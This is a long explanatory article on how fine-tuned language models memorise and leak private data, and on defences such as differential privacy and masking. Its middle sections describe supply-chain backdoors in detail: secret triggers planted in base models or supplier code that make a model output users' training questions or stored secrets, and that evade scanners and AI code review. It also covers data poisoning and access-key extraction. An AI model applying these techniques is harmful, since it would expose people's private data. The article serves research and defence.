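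The other datasets add little evidence of memorisation. Greedy decoding recovered no names from the pathology reports. On the invented financial documents, fine-tuning raised the number of recovered names from 3,402 to 3,601, but the number of different names fell from 1,758 to 1,720. These documents often reuse stock names such as "John Doe". Their recovery rate was two to four percentage points higher in English and Spanish than in German, Italian and Swedish.

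A longer prefix helped, as it had with GPT-Neo. Success rose sharply between 25 and 50 tokens and only slightly beyond that.

### Four protections compared

Szep and colleagues also tested four ways to reduce leakage. The first was training with differential privacy. The second was unlearning, which uses further training after fine-tuning to lower the probability of selected names. The third, regularisation, did much the same during fine-tuning. The fourth was preference training, which used pairs of texts to train the model to prefer a version with the names masked over one with the names left in.

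They repeated three of these with several random seeds on Llama 3.2 1B and the discharge letters. The table shows the averages, again with the first letter given only for the right name. The quality score compares the meaning of the model's follow-up plan with that of the real one.

| Training | Quality | Right name | Any name |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.523 | 25 | 1,940 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.719 | 46 | 1,562 |
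| Differential privacy, epsilon 6 | 0.701 | 27 | 327 |
| Unlearning | 0.700 | 29 | 1,631 |
| Preference training | 0.721 | 31 | 1,343 |

Differential privacy produced the fewest correct names and by far the fewest names overall, but slightly reduced quality. Szep and colleagues see substantial room for improvement because even the best methods reduced the recovery of correct names by only about 40%. But 27 correct names is almost the same as the base model's 25, so there may have been little memorisation left to remove.

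In the one reported run, regularisation increased the number of correct names recovered without the first letter from 1 to 2,006 instead of reducing it, though the 2,006 were repetitions of only 17 different names.

The ranking changed with the larger Llama 3.1 8B. Preference training cut the number of names of any kind from 5,469 to 18, while differential privacy cut it to 1,177. The quality score fell from 0.739 to 0.701 with preference training and to 0.715 with differential privacy. Since the base model produced 1,781 names without having seen the letters, a count of 18 suggests that preference training taught the model to avoid writing names. That helps against this attack, but the names may still be in the weights. The training pairs also looked much like the test, since both had a stretch of text followed by names.

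Protection reduced performance much more on the other datasets. Differential privacy with an epsilon of 6 lowered the score on the pathology reports from 0.86 to 0.55, although hardly any names had leaked from them. On the financial documents, it lowered accuracy from 87% to 75%, and to 66% with an epsilon of 2. Preference training lowered accuracy only to 79% and reduced the number of names recovered by about a quarter.

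### What is left of the rule about repetition

Earlier work on GPT-2 and GPT-Neo found that text is easier to extract the more often it appears in the training data. Both 2026 studies present their results as qualifying that rule, but one has much stronger evidence than the other.

Szep and colleagues compared how often each name occurred in the discharge letters with how often their attack produced it. In a linear fit, frequency accounted for less than 24% of the variation (R² = 0.237), and the attack produced a name once more for about every 21 additional occurrences. Names in the letters' headers were among the most frequent, but the model memorised them only when the learning rate was about ten times as high. The researchers suggest that a name's context and its usefulness for the task matter more than frequency.

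This comparison counted any name in the output, with the first letter given, so it includes guesses that a base model would also make. How far it challenges the older rule again depends on masking. If the loss covered only the answers, we would expect a weak link, because the model never had to predict the repeated names. If the loss covered the whole letter, the result is harder to reconcile with the earlier findings.

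The OpenAI result is better supported but narrower in scope. Repetition still increased memorisation when the model had to predict a code that wasn't in the question, but hundreds of repetitions made no difference when the code was there. Older experiments seldom encountered this exception because a base model trains on every token of a document, with no separate question to copy from. For chat models, counting every appearance of a secret in the data is therefore misleading. It would be better to count only the answers that contain the secret when the text before them doesn't.

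Even that count would leave out the timing and the other canaries. *TRAP* (2026) attributes memorisation in fine-tuning to several conditions, including training length, learning rate, the amount and mixture of data, task difficulty and model size.

### How a test can mislead

The OpenAI experiments show two opposite mistakes a developer could make with canaries. A developer who leaves the code in the test question will see the model reproduce it perfectly and may mistake this for memorisation. One who trains the model on canaries with the code visible in the question, then hides it for the test, will find no memorisation and may wrongly conclude that account numbers typed by support staff are safe too. Schwarzschild and colleagues recommend testing with the secret visible, hidden and replaced by another, and placing it at several positions in the training data. They also warn that failing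 to recover a code shows only that the prompts and decoding rules tested did not extract it.

Counting any name in the output can also mislead. Szep and colleagues tried prompts that asked the model to restore missing text. With one of these, the fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B produced 17,725 different names from the discharge letters, compared with 1,334 from the prefix alone. The base model, which had never seen the letters, produced 17,282 of the names with the same prompt. Szep and colleagues take the fine-tuned model's increase as a sign that the plain prefix underestimates memorisation, but a likely reason for both high counts is that the prompt led the models to repeat the prefix, including the names in it.

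A test based on probabilities can miss part of the secret. In *Probe Choice Changes Canary-Memorization Verdicts*, Fan, Zhuang and Li (2026) planted secrets, called canaries, in Qwen2.5-VL 7B, then fine-tuned it further on unrelated data and checked whether it had retained them. Their main test was the average loss over the first 20 tokens of the answer. In the text canaries, the answer began with ten tokens of introduction and a label, so the test covered only nine of the secret's 13 tokens.

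In one case, the average loss changed by only 0.0001, but the model now got the secret wrong in 7 of 60 attempts with greedy decoding. Its loss had jumped on the secret's last token, which was outside the window. With 15 more samples per attempt, the model produced the secret in 58 of the 60 attempts.

In another case, the model still reproduced every secret, although the average loss rose by 0.0150, which looked like forgetting. About 99% of the rise came from the introductory words. In the third case, the model had only partly learned the secrets and never reproduced one. The loss on the whole secret rose slightly, although the average loss fell, which looked like better recall.

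Fan and colleagues picked these cases after seeing the results of 34 training conditions, and two smaller models did not show the same three patterns. Their results therefore show how such a test can fail, but not how often. They recommend measuring the loss on the whole secret separately from the loss on the surrounding text, sampling several outputs, and comparing the true secret with decoys of the same form. Exposure already includes this last comparison.

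## When the supplier of the base model is the attacker

The attacks in the earlier sections assume that nobody has tampered with the base model. But a company that downloads its base model has to trust the supplier, who can prepare the model to leak the data the company later fine-tunes it on. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs*, tampered with four base models and then fine-tuned them on 5,000 examples of the kind a company might hold. They recovered up to 76.3% of the users' questions in those examples word for word, using only the fine-tuned models' text output.

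Earlier attacks of this kind needed more access or achieved less. In *Privacy Backdoors*, Feng and Tramèr (2024) altered the weights of an image model and of BERT, an older language model, so that fine-tuning stored individual examples in them. Each altered part of the network reacts to one example, copies it into its weights and then switches off, so later training doesn't overwrite it. They reconstructed dozens of examples, but they had to read the fine-tuned weights, which a company that offers only a chat window doesn't release. A second 2024 paper with the main title *Privacy Backdoors* describes a tampered base model that makes membership inference easier. That attacker only needs to query the fine-tuned model, but must already have the text being tested.

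### How the habit carries over

A chat model's training text contains users' questions and the assistant's replies. A model trained on both learns to write in either role, but a chat window shows only what it writes as the assistant, so an attacker can't simply ask it to begin a user's question and see what follows.

The tampering gets around this. Before releasing the model, the supplier trains it to answer a secret trigger with a question from the supplier's own training data. The supplier has never seen the company's questions, so the model can't learn them yet, but it learns the general habit of writing what a user would write whenever the trigger appears. Fine-tuning then changes what the model predicts users will write, and the trigger makes it output the company's questions.

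Suppose the supplier's data included "What is the capital of Peru?" and a clinic later fine-tunes the model on questions such as "What can I take for back pain while breastfeeding?" The trigger might produce the question about Peru before the clinic's training and the one about back pain afterwards.

Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation by comparing the words the models wrote after "Please". In the user's role, a fine-tuned model gave "provide" a probability of 0.16. In the assistant's role, after the trigger, the tampered model gave it 0.17 and an untampered one 0.06. They also compared the whole distributions using KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. The divergence between the two roles was 0.61 without tampering and 0.11 with it.

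Fine-tuning does little to remove the planted behaviour, probably because the company's data contain nothing like the trigger. Other planted behaviour survives less well. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a model that reveals its operator's hidden instructions when the input has a certain length. The attack still worked about 40% of the time after the model was trained further on an unrelated task, sorting news articles.

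### What the tampered models revealed

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned four models (Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 2.5 32B) on two sets of 5,000 examples. The Dolly set contains general instructions, and the Finance set mixes financial questions with general ones. The supplier's own data contained none of the Dolly questions and only 0.28% of the Finance questions, so the models must have learned nearly all the recovered questions elsewhere.

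The attacker can ask for a question that begins with a particular word. In the practical test, the attacker took common opening words from public datasets, dropped those that the model didn't seem to recognise, and collected 2,000 outputs for each of the rest. The highest rate in this test was 76.3%. In an ideal test, the attacker knew every opening word and how many questions began with it. The attacker then extracted 94.9% of the questions from Qwen 2.5 32B, but needed 200 outputs per question, or a million in all.

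The practical test was somewhat easier than a real attack, because Dolly was one of the three public datasets that supplied the opening words. The 30 most common opening words from the other two covered only 63.6% of the Dolly questions and 44.3% of the Finance questions. However, the attack doesn't depend on guessing these words. In 15,000 outputs from Qwen 2.5 7B, it recovered 41.3% of the Dolly questions without them and 39.6% with them. The same request recovered far fewer from an untampered Qwen 2.5 7B, although the paper gives two figures for this, 9.1% and 5.0%.

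The next table shows how closely the best of ten outputs from each of the four models matched a training question when the attacker knew the opening words. The match is measured from the first word, and a score of 100 means an exact copy.

| Model | Dolly, untampered | Dolly, tampered | Finance, untampered | Finance, tampered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 23.5 | 49.4 | 19.4 | 38.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 27.4 | 63.5 | 31.6 | 71.6 |
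| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.8 | 81.5 | 28.5 | 67.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 33.0 | 81.3 | 38.2 | 76.5 |

The untampered scores overstate memorisation because they count any question that happens to start like a real one. The gap between the columns is better evidence, and it is large for every model.

Zhang and colleagues also report success with mathematics questions, which differ much more from the supplier's data. But the figures for this test are identical to those for Finance, so one set is probably a copying mistake. A separate experiment supports the claim: a tampered Llama 3.1 8B scored 83.0 on mathematics questions.

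### The company must train on the questions

The attack works only if the company's training loss covers the users' questions as well as the answers. Zhang and colleagues used version 0.15.1 of Hugging Face's TRL, a popular fine-tuning tool that included the questions in the loss by default.

They repeated the Dolly test on the tampered Qwen 2.5 7B with the questions masked. The score fell from 63.5 to 14.3, below the 27.4 of an untampered model that had trained on the questions. They conclude that masking makes extraction infeasible. This is a single test on one model, but the result is what one would expect if the trigger only gives access to questions the model has already memorised.

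Masking is therefore the simplest protection against this attack, though it doesn't protect private details in the answers.

### Defences that failed, and one that was costly

A company could test a downloaded model for tampering by asking it for its training questions. This works if the supplier used an ordinary request as the trigger. After fine-tuning on Dolly, a tampered Qwen 2.5 7B revealed 26.7% of the questions in response to a differently worded request, compared with 4.6% for an untampered model. When Zhang and colleagues used a meaningless phrase as the trigger instead, the ordinary request revealed only 6.2%, too little to raise much suspicion, while the phrase itself revealed 35.9%.

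Longer fine-tuning made the leak worse, because the model memorised the company's questions more thoroughly. Other common steps had little effect. The table shows the scores on Dolly, again for the best of ten outputs.

| Change by the company | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5 | 81.5 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 63.1 | 72.0 |
| Storing weights less precisely | 66.0 | 81.3 |
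| Adding 1,000 safety examples | 72.4 | 79.7 |

LoRA gave little protection here, although it had sharply reduced membership inference in Ilić and colleagues' tests. The safety examples, which taught the models to refuse harmful requests, made Llama refuse the trigger more often, but the attacker could ask again and discard the refusals.

Differential privacy stopped the attack. On mathematics questions, it cut the tampered Llama 3.1 8B's score from 83.0 to 3.0 at an epsilon of 4. However, the model's accuracy on a mathematics test fell from 14.0% to 1.2%, and training needed about one and a half times as much memory and time. Even at an epsilon of 100, accuracy was 4.6%. Private training had reduced performance much less in the studies of email replies and hospital letters, so the difficulty of the task or the training settings may explain part of this loss.

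Feng and Tramèr show that relying on a loose epsilon to limit the damage is unsafe with an untrusted base model. Real attacks often extract less than the guarantee allows, but the weights Feng and Tramèr altered made the actual leakage nearly as large as the theoretical maximum.

### Passwords and the supplier's code

The questions in Dolly and Finance are mostly ordinary sentences, which are easier to reproduce than a random password, so a method that recovers many of them may still miss a rare string of random characters. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*, planted invented phone numbers, access keys and other secrets in the inputs of three datasets, and Zhang and colleagues' method recovered none of them. However, Li, Zhou and colleagues' scoring also required a check code that only their own attack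 produces, so the zero may partly reflect how they counted.

Their own attack recovered more than 98% of the secrets in each dataset. It uses a different kind of tampering, in which the supplier hides instructions in the code that comes with the model. The company runs this code during fine-tuning, even if it trains on a computer with no internet connection. The code makes the model memorise any secrets it finds, and the supplier can later retrieve them through the chat window.

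A company can avoid this attack by refusing to run a supplier's code, but that rules out many popular models. Li and colleagues found that nearly half of the 60 most popular text-generation models on Hugging Face require users to run such code. Inspecting the code may not be enough either, as four automatic scanners raised no alerts. Two AI models reviewed the code 30 times in total and never identified the theft, though they flagged parts of it as unusual.

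Differentially private training with an epsilon of 4 stopped this attack too, but it removed more than half of the model's improvement from fine-tuning. The supplier's code could also turn the protection off.

### Attackers who don't supply the model

An outsider can tamper with a base model by getting text into its training data. *Teach LLMs to Phish* (Panda, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2024) studied an attacker who adds a few dozen harmless-looking sentences, for instance by posting them on a website that the supplier will copy. Training on these sentences teaches the model to memorise the kind of secret that may later appear in its fine-tuning data.

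The attack recovered 12-digit numbers in 10% to 80% of attempts, depending on what the attacker knew and how often the number appeared. It never succeeded without the added sentences. These rates are optimistic for the attacker, who could try after every training step in the tests but would really have to wait for the finished model. In most tests, Panda and colleagues also added the sentences after the base model's main training, which left less time for the model to forget them.

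Even if the supplier of the base model is honest, a company can be attacked through fine-tuning data it collects from the public. In the crowdsourcing study by Furukawa and Oprea, the attacker is an ordinary contributor, who in the main experiments submits both the questions and the answers of the poisoned examples. A weaker attacker can only chat with the company's assistant, which writes the answers, and hope that the company trains on the conversations. With 100 poisoned examples, this weaker attacker raised the share of mathematics questions recovered from Qwen 2.5 14B from 2.38% to 3.49%, while an attacker who also wrote the answers raised it to 8.44%.

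A larger dataset did not make the poisoning less effective. With 100 poisoned examples, Qwen 2.5 7B revealed between 6.5% and 7.5% of the mathematics questions, whether the company had 2,500 examples or 10,000. Making ten times as many queries raised the rate to 19.31%.

Furukawa and Oprea also repeated the supplier's attack, but their results were much weaker than the original's. Across four models and three datasets, the attack recovered between 0.2% and 5.7% of the questions almost word for word. On the same Finance collection that Zhang and colleagues used, the tampered Qwen 2.5 7B yielded 1.04%, less than the 2.22% from an untampered one.

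The two studies are not directly comparable. Furukawa and Oprea collected fewer outputs than Zhang and colleagues did in their practical test, but that can't fully explain the difference in results, since 15,000 outputs had been enough to recover about 40% of Dolly. Furukawa and Oprea also trained for three passes through the data instead of five, which could matter a great deal because extraction rose steeply between the second and fourth passes in Wang and colleagues' tests. The 76.3% figure is therefore a poor guide to what a supplier could steal from a company that trains for fewer passes.

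### Who could do it, and who would notice

Zhang and colleagues carried out this attack with public data and four data-centre processors, so a small group could tamper with an open model and upload the result. Persuading a company with valuable data to use that model would be harder. A well-known supplier could do it easily but would have a reputation to lose. A company can lower the risk of attack by downloading the original model from a source it trusts.

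That precaution doesn't help against a dishonest insider. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) considers companies that fine-tune models for clients. A single employee could add a trigger to the training data and delete the evidence, and the client could not detect the resulting behaviour without knowing the trigger.

The attacker must also find out which products use the tampered model. Developers often name their base model. If they don't, the attacker can identify it using a second planted trigger that produces a fixed response. After fine-tuning, Qwen 2.5 7B gave this response in 99% of attempts and Llama 3.1 8B in 81%.

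Ordinary quality tests would probably miss the tampering. It changed the four models' scores on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, by no more than about one percentage point each. The theft would be easier to spot, because the practical attack needs tens or hundreds of thousands of outputs in response to similar messages. An operator could limit queries, look for repeated messages or compare outgoing text with its training data. Query limits would be less effective against the attack through the supplier's code, which needs fewer than 900 queries to retrieve about 850 secrets.

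Zhang and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and Furukawa and Oprea all attacked models they had prepared themselves, and none of the three groups reports a real case. The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried, because a victim that doesn't keep and examine its query logs might never find out.

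## Access keys in models that write code

Most of the secrets in the experiments so far were invented or came from emails that have been public for years. Models that write code have also memorised real access keys. An access key is a long string that a program sends to an online service, such as a payment company, to prove that it may use an account. Anyone else who has the string can often use the account too.

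In *Decoding Secret Memorization in Code LLMs Through Token-Level Characterization*, Nie, Xu and colleagues (2024) counted 1,076 genuine keys in the output of five public code models, which no company had fine-tuned on its own code. In *Practical Secrets Extraction Against Black-Box LLMs*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on code containing keys and recovered about half of the keys from one of them without seeing any probabilities.

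### How keys reach the training data

Programmers are supposed to store keys separately from their code, but typing a key straight into the program is quicker. If they then publish the program on GitHub, a code-sharing site, the key becomes public too, and code models learn from what is on GitHub. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counts 28.6 million new keys, passwords and similar secrets in public GitHub commits (saved changes to code) in 2025, up 34% from 2024. The figure for 2021 was 11 million.

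GitGuardian sells software that looks for such secrets, so it has an interest in alarming totals. It reports that the number of public commits grew by 43% in 2025, so the average commit contained slightly fewer secrets than the year before.

Warning programmers doesn't always stop them from uploading secrets. In a 2022 study cited in *Understanding Privacy Risks in Code Models Through Training Dynamics* (Yang, Velasco and colleagues, 2025), developers dismissed nearly half of a scanner's warnings as false alarms and uploaded the secrets anyway.

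A company that fine-tunes a model on its own code will mostly use code it has never published. SC Media's *AI coding assistants twice as likely to leak secrets* (2026), an article about the GitGuardian report, reports that about a third of internal code repositories contained secrets, and that internal repositories were six times as likely to contain them as public ones. Office chat and project-tracking tools accounted for another 28% of the internal incidents, so a model fine-tuned on staff messages could also pick up keys.

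Users also paste keys into their conversations with AI systems. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) searched a collection of such conversations about code, checked the 209 most suspicious by hand, and found real keys in 111 of them. In 84 cases the user had supplied the key, but some users had sent the same one repeatedly, so there were only 34 different keys, some of which still worked. Whether a model trained on these conversations would memorise the keys depends largely on whether the training loss covers the users' messages or only the replies.

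### Why a random key is a clean test

It is often hard to tell whether a model has memorised a piece of code. In *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation* (2025), a study of fine-tuned code models, 25.2% of the memorised snippets were control-flow statements, such as "if" and "for", and most of those matches were approximate. A programmer who had never seen the training data could easily write similar statements.

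Nobody writes the same random key by accident. Suppose a key has 30 characters, each drawn at random from 32 symbols. There are then

$$32^{30} = 2^{150} \approx 1.4 \times 10^{45}$$

possible keys, and a trillion guesses have less than one chance in 10³³ of including the right one. If a model writes the key exactly, and the key isn't in the prompt, the model has almost certainly memorised it. Email addresses and common passwords offer no such certainty, because a model can often guess them.

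An exact match does not show when the model memorised the key. The base model may have learned it from GitHub before fine-tuning. Some memorised keys are also worthless, because they are examples from a service's public documentation that thousands of programmers have copied.

Random keys are also harder to extract than most personal data, because they are long and a key with one wrong character opens nothing.

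### Genuine keys among invented ones

Code models often write something that looks like a key where one belongs, whether or not they have memorised any. *Your Code Secret Belongs to Me* (2023) measured how many of these strings are real. The researchers removed keys from public code files, had six code-completion tools fill the gaps, and examined only the tools' text output. GitHub Copilot produced 2,702 plausible keys, of which 200 (7.4%) were genuine. The study also reported two valid keys, but both were examples from public documentation.

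Codex, the model then behind Copilot, also leaked other private details. In *CodexLeaks*, a 2023 study, about 8% of the prompts extracted personal or secret information.

Nie and colleagues gave their attacker more access, letting it read the models' token probabilities and choose each token itself, which makes this a gray-box attack. They took 1,200 public code files, each containing one of six kinds of key. They cut each file off where the secret part of the key began and had five models continue it. They counted a key as genuine if it still worked or if they found it in public code other than as a usage example.

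| Model | Plausible keys | Genuine keys | Genuine share |
|---|---|---|---|
| StableCode 3B | 509 | 95 | 19% |
| CodeGen2.5 7B | 615 | 199 | 32% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 467 | 214 | 46% |
| CodeLlama 13B | 698 | 358 | 51% |
| StarCoder2 15B | 395 | 210 | 53% |

In genuine keys, the first few tokens usually had lower probabilities and the later ones had probabilities close to 1. For one kind of key, the tenth token had a probability above 0.9 in all 100 genuine examples, while the probabilities in invented keys varied widely. Greedy decoding can easily miss a genuine key by choosing a wrong token near the start.

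Ordinary beam search found 845 genuine keys on the same files. Nie and colleagues' more elaborate method, which uses these patterns, found 27% more. The text-only method from *Your Code Secret Belongs to Me* found 230. Seeing the probabilities explains only part of the gap between 230 and 845, because the two methods also gave the models different amounts of surrounding code.

The total of 1,076 adds up the results for five models, so it counts a key more than once if several of them had memorised it. The most common kind of genuine key was a test key for a payment service, which programmers use to try out software without moving real money. When the researchers tried eight further kinds of key, including one for live payments, only 81 of 1,139 plausible strings were genuine.

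Nie and colleagues call their count a lower bound because they could not confirm keys that owners had cancelled and deleted from GitHub, and classified those keys as invented.

The files in this test were public, so anyone who found one could have read the key in it. Extraction matters more for keys that were never public or that the owner has since removed. A removed key counted here only if it still worked or remained in another public file, so the study provides little evidence of how often models leak such keys.

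### Keys in fine-tuned models

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned several code models on 9,000 files of Java code. The files contained at least 1,500 examples each of keys, passwords, usernames, email addresses, personal names and IP addresses, the numbers that identify computers on a network. After each epoch, the researchers recorded the probability that the model gave to the right token. Averaging over E epochs gives a score they call confidence:

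$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1}{E} \sum_{e=1}^{E} p_e$$

Here p_e is the probability after epoch e. They also computed the standard deviation of these probabilities, to see how steadily the model learned. For example, a token whose probability goes from 0.1 to 0.5 to 0.9 has a confidence of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.33. One that stays at 0.5 has the same confidence and a standard deviation of zero.

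IP addresses were easy to learn and leaked often, while keys and passwords were hard to learn and leaked less. Items the model stayed uncertain about leaked more in some settings and less in others. A developer who judges a model by its average leakage rate for all personal data could therefore overestimate the risk to keys and underestimate the risk to IP addresses.

Yang and colleagues present this as the first causal evidence that the type of data affects leakage. But the link between confidence and leakage is partly true by definition, because a model reproduces a string by giving its tokens a high probability. Some of the difference between types may also come from strings so common in programs that a model can write them without having memorised any particular file, such as 127.0.0.1, the address a computer uses for itself. The files also came from a collection widely used to train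 code models, so the base models may have already memorised some of the secrets.

Zhao and colleagues avoided that last problem by creating the keys themselves and keeping them private. They obtained 100 keys from each of five online services, placed them in short pieces of code, and fine-tuned three open models on that code. The loss covered all of the code, including the keys. Their attacker saw only the models' output. The table shows how many of the 100 keys from each service the attacker recovered.

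| Fine-tuned model | Greedy decoding, average | Zhao and colleagues' attack, average | Same attack, lowest and highest service |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 7B | 28.0 | 35.0 | 5 and 62 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 30.0 | 35.0 | 13 and 56 |
| Llama 3 8B | 44.2 | 49.4 | 17 and 65 |

Hiding the probabilities did not protect these keys, because greedy decoding alone still recovered between 28 and 44 of every 100 on average. The full attack recovered only five to seven more per 100. The largest relative improvement for any one service was 67%, from three keys to five.

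The rates would probably be lower for a real company. The training sets were tiny and every sample contained a key, whereas a company's keys would be spread through a lot of other code. The attacker in the tests also had code that closely resembled the samples. With less similar code, the share of genuine keys among the candidates fell for two of the five services and barely changed for the other three.

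Even with closely matching code, only 2% to 24% of the plausible candidate keys were genuine, depending on the service. An attacker would have to try them one by one, and a service could detect a run of failed attempts.

### Revoking a key and scanning for it

The owner of a leaked key can have the service cancel it and issue a new one. The model may still produce the old key, but the key no longer works, so nobody has to retrain the model. A patient whose date of birth or diagnosis leaks cannot replace it in this way. Replacing keys regularly helps even if the owner never learns of a leak. If a company fine-tunes a model in March and replaces all its keys in June, an attacker who extracts the old keys in September cannot use them.

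Keys are easier to search for than most private details because many services issue them in a fixed format. A company can scan for them in its code before programmers commit it, in the training set before fine-tuning, and in the model's output. According to SC Media, GitGuardian recommends scanning before each commit, keeping secrets in a central encrypted store and replacing them automatically.

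Yang and colleagues tried three existing scanners when they built their dataset and found all of them unsatisfactory. They combined fixed rules with a language model instead, and estimated from a hand-checked sample that between 84.2% and 94.5% of what they collected was plausibly sensitive. That estimate covers names and addresses as well as keys, and does not measure how many secrets the search missed.

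Many owners also fail to revoke leaked keys. In January 2026, GitGuardian retested credentials that it had confirmed as valid in 2022, and more than 64% still worked, compared with nearly 70% a year earlier. A key that has been public for four years has had plenty of time to enter a training set. GitGuardian also warns against fixing only the leaks that a program can confirm as valid, because this misses 46% of the critical ones.

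None of these studies reports anyone stealing a working key from a model outside research. In the real incidents that Yang and colleagues describe, the keys and passwords could be read without a language model. A programmer published code on GitHub containing a password-like credential for one of Toyota's data servers, and it stayed there for five years, giving access to data on more than 290,000 customers. Microsoft researchers accidentally exposed private keys and passwords when they published a training dataset. A thief has little reason to extract keys from a model while millions are available in public code. But if a key exists only in a company's private code, a model fine-tuned on that code may be the only place an outsider can get it.

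## Defences that carry a guarantee, and those that do not

Cancelling a leaked access key makes it useless, but most private data needs protection before anyone queries the model. Differential privacy is the best-tested protection with a mathematical guarantee, and it stopped the attacks on email replies and on tampered base models. However, the guarantee usually covers a single record, and the same private detail often appears in several.

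### Clipping and noise

At each step of ordinary training, the software takes a batch of records and computes a gradient. This is a list of numbers, one for each weight, that gives the direction in which to change the weights to lower the loss. Private training limits how much any one record can affect that direction:

1. The software picks a batch at random, with the same small chance of selection for every record.
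2. It computes a separate gradient for each record. If a gradient is longer than a fixed limit C, the software shrinks it to length C, which researchers call clipping.
3. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise to every number in the total, and uses the result to change the weights.
4. An accounting program calculates epsilon for a chosen delta from the amount of noise, the chance of selection and the number of steps.

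If g_i is the gradient of record i, B is the batch size and σ sets the amount of noise, the direction used at each step is

$$\tilde{g} = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i} \frac{g_i}{\max(1, \lVert g_i \rVert / C)} + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right)$$

Suppose a model has only two weights, the clipping limit C and the noise multiplier σ are both 1, and one record has the gradient (3, 4), of length 5. Clipping reduces it to (0.6, 0.8), of length 1. The typical noise in any one direction is also 1, which helps hide whether the record was in the batch. But a thousand records with the same clipped gradient add up to a gradient of length 1,000, which the noise hardly affects, so the model can learn that door codes have four digits without learning the code for Larch Street.

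Keeping a separate gradient for every record takes much more memory and time than ordinary training, as *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) points out. However, *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (2025) reports that efficient private training settings need 5 to 100 times less computation than baseline ones for similar privacy and quality. The software is also becoming easier to get. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, 2026) presents a free Google library for fine-tuning the company's Gemma models privately.

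A published epsilon can understate the privacy loss. The accounting assumes that the software draws every batch at random, but many programs shuffle the data once and work through it in order, which can give weaker privacy. Charles, Ganesh and colleagues (2024) took this shortcut in their experiments for *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy*, but they warn against using it to report guarantees for sensitive data.

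### A secret in ten records

The guarantee is weaker for a secret that k records share, and *Statistical Inference in the Differential Privacy Model* (2021) gives a general formula for it:

$$\varepsilon_k = k\varepsilon, \qquad \delta_k = k\, e^{(k-1)\varepsilon}\, \delta$$

An epsilon of 1 and a delta of 5×10⁻⁶ are strict settings for a single record. For ten records, epsilon rises to 10 and delta to about 0.4. A sharper formula in *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten* (2022) lowers that delta to about 0.064.

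An attacker without the model guesses a four-digit door code with probability 0.0001. If the code is in one record, the guarantee limits the success rate of an attack on the model to 2.7 × 0.0001 + 0.000005, or about 0.0003. If it is in ten records, the limit is 22,026 × 0.0001 plus a larger delta, which is more than 1, so the guarantee rules out nothing. For a long random password in ten records, the first term is almost zero, but the delta term still allows a success rate of up to 40%, or 6% with the sharper formula.

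The general formula therefore can't explain why the private Smart Reply model, with ten copies of each secret, leaked no credentials. It is pessimistic because it applies to any private algorithm and ignores how training works. Ten records can affect a training step only if they are in the batch, and usually few or none of them are. Charles and colleagues used this to calculate the exact guarantee for the clip-and-noise method. In their examples, epsilon grew almost in proportion to the number of records, while the general method made it grow exponentially. *Tight End-to-End Accounting for Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2026) also calls general conversions loose. But even proportional growth raises an epsilon of 1 to about 10 for ten records, which allows a factor of about 22,000.

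### Protecting everything one person wrote

A company can instead set the guarantee to cover everything one user contributed. A guarantee for each email protects people unevenly, as Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024) show with the Enron emails in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*. Half of the senders in their training set wrote at most two emails, but one wrote 5,049 and would get far less protection than most other senders.

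Two common methods extend the guarantee to all of a user's records. The first keeps at most a few records from each user, trains on them as before and adds enough extra noise to protect those records as a group. The second samples users at random instead of records, averages the gradients within each user and clips each average.

Both can make the model worse at predicting text. Chua and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 on up to ten emails per sender, using the method that adds extra noise. Perplexity on new emails was 19.5 without noise, 28.5 at an epsilon of 8 and 35.2 at an epsilon of 1. On book summaries, with each book treated as a user, it rose only from 25.6 to 27.0 at an epsilon of 8. Keeping fewer records reduces the noise but discards data. With two emails per sender, perplexity was 23.0 even without noise.

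Charles and colleagues tested both methods on a model with 350 million parameters. Sampling users usually worked better, especially when each user's records were varied. A later summary, *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy* (Ganesh and Charles, 2025), reports that models fine-tuned with either method outperformed the model before fine-tuning. It suggests using the median number of records per user as the cap when sampling records. Charles and colleagues report that sampling users is significantly better under strict privacy settings, but the summary names those settings as an exception, at least on one news dataset. Sampling users also requires changes throughout the training software, and *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) found it in none of the well-known libraries.

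Most tests on larger models still use guarantees that protect single records. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the six-billion-parameter GPT-J on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, treating each stretch of 512 tokens as a record. They then had the model write articles and measured the share of its claims that the real articles supported.

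| Model | Articles on recent AI topics | Articles on science |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Private, epsilon 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Private, epsilon 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

Private training removed most of the benefit of fine-tuning, and all of it for the AI articles at an epsilon of 8. Even so, the privately trained models often had lower perplexity than the ordinary one. Many of the defence tests described earlier measured quality by perplexity, so they may have missed this kind of damage. Ramesh and colleagues also found that a private model learned a fact only if the fact recurred several times in the training data. Private training suppresses rare facts as well as rare secrets because it treats them the same way.

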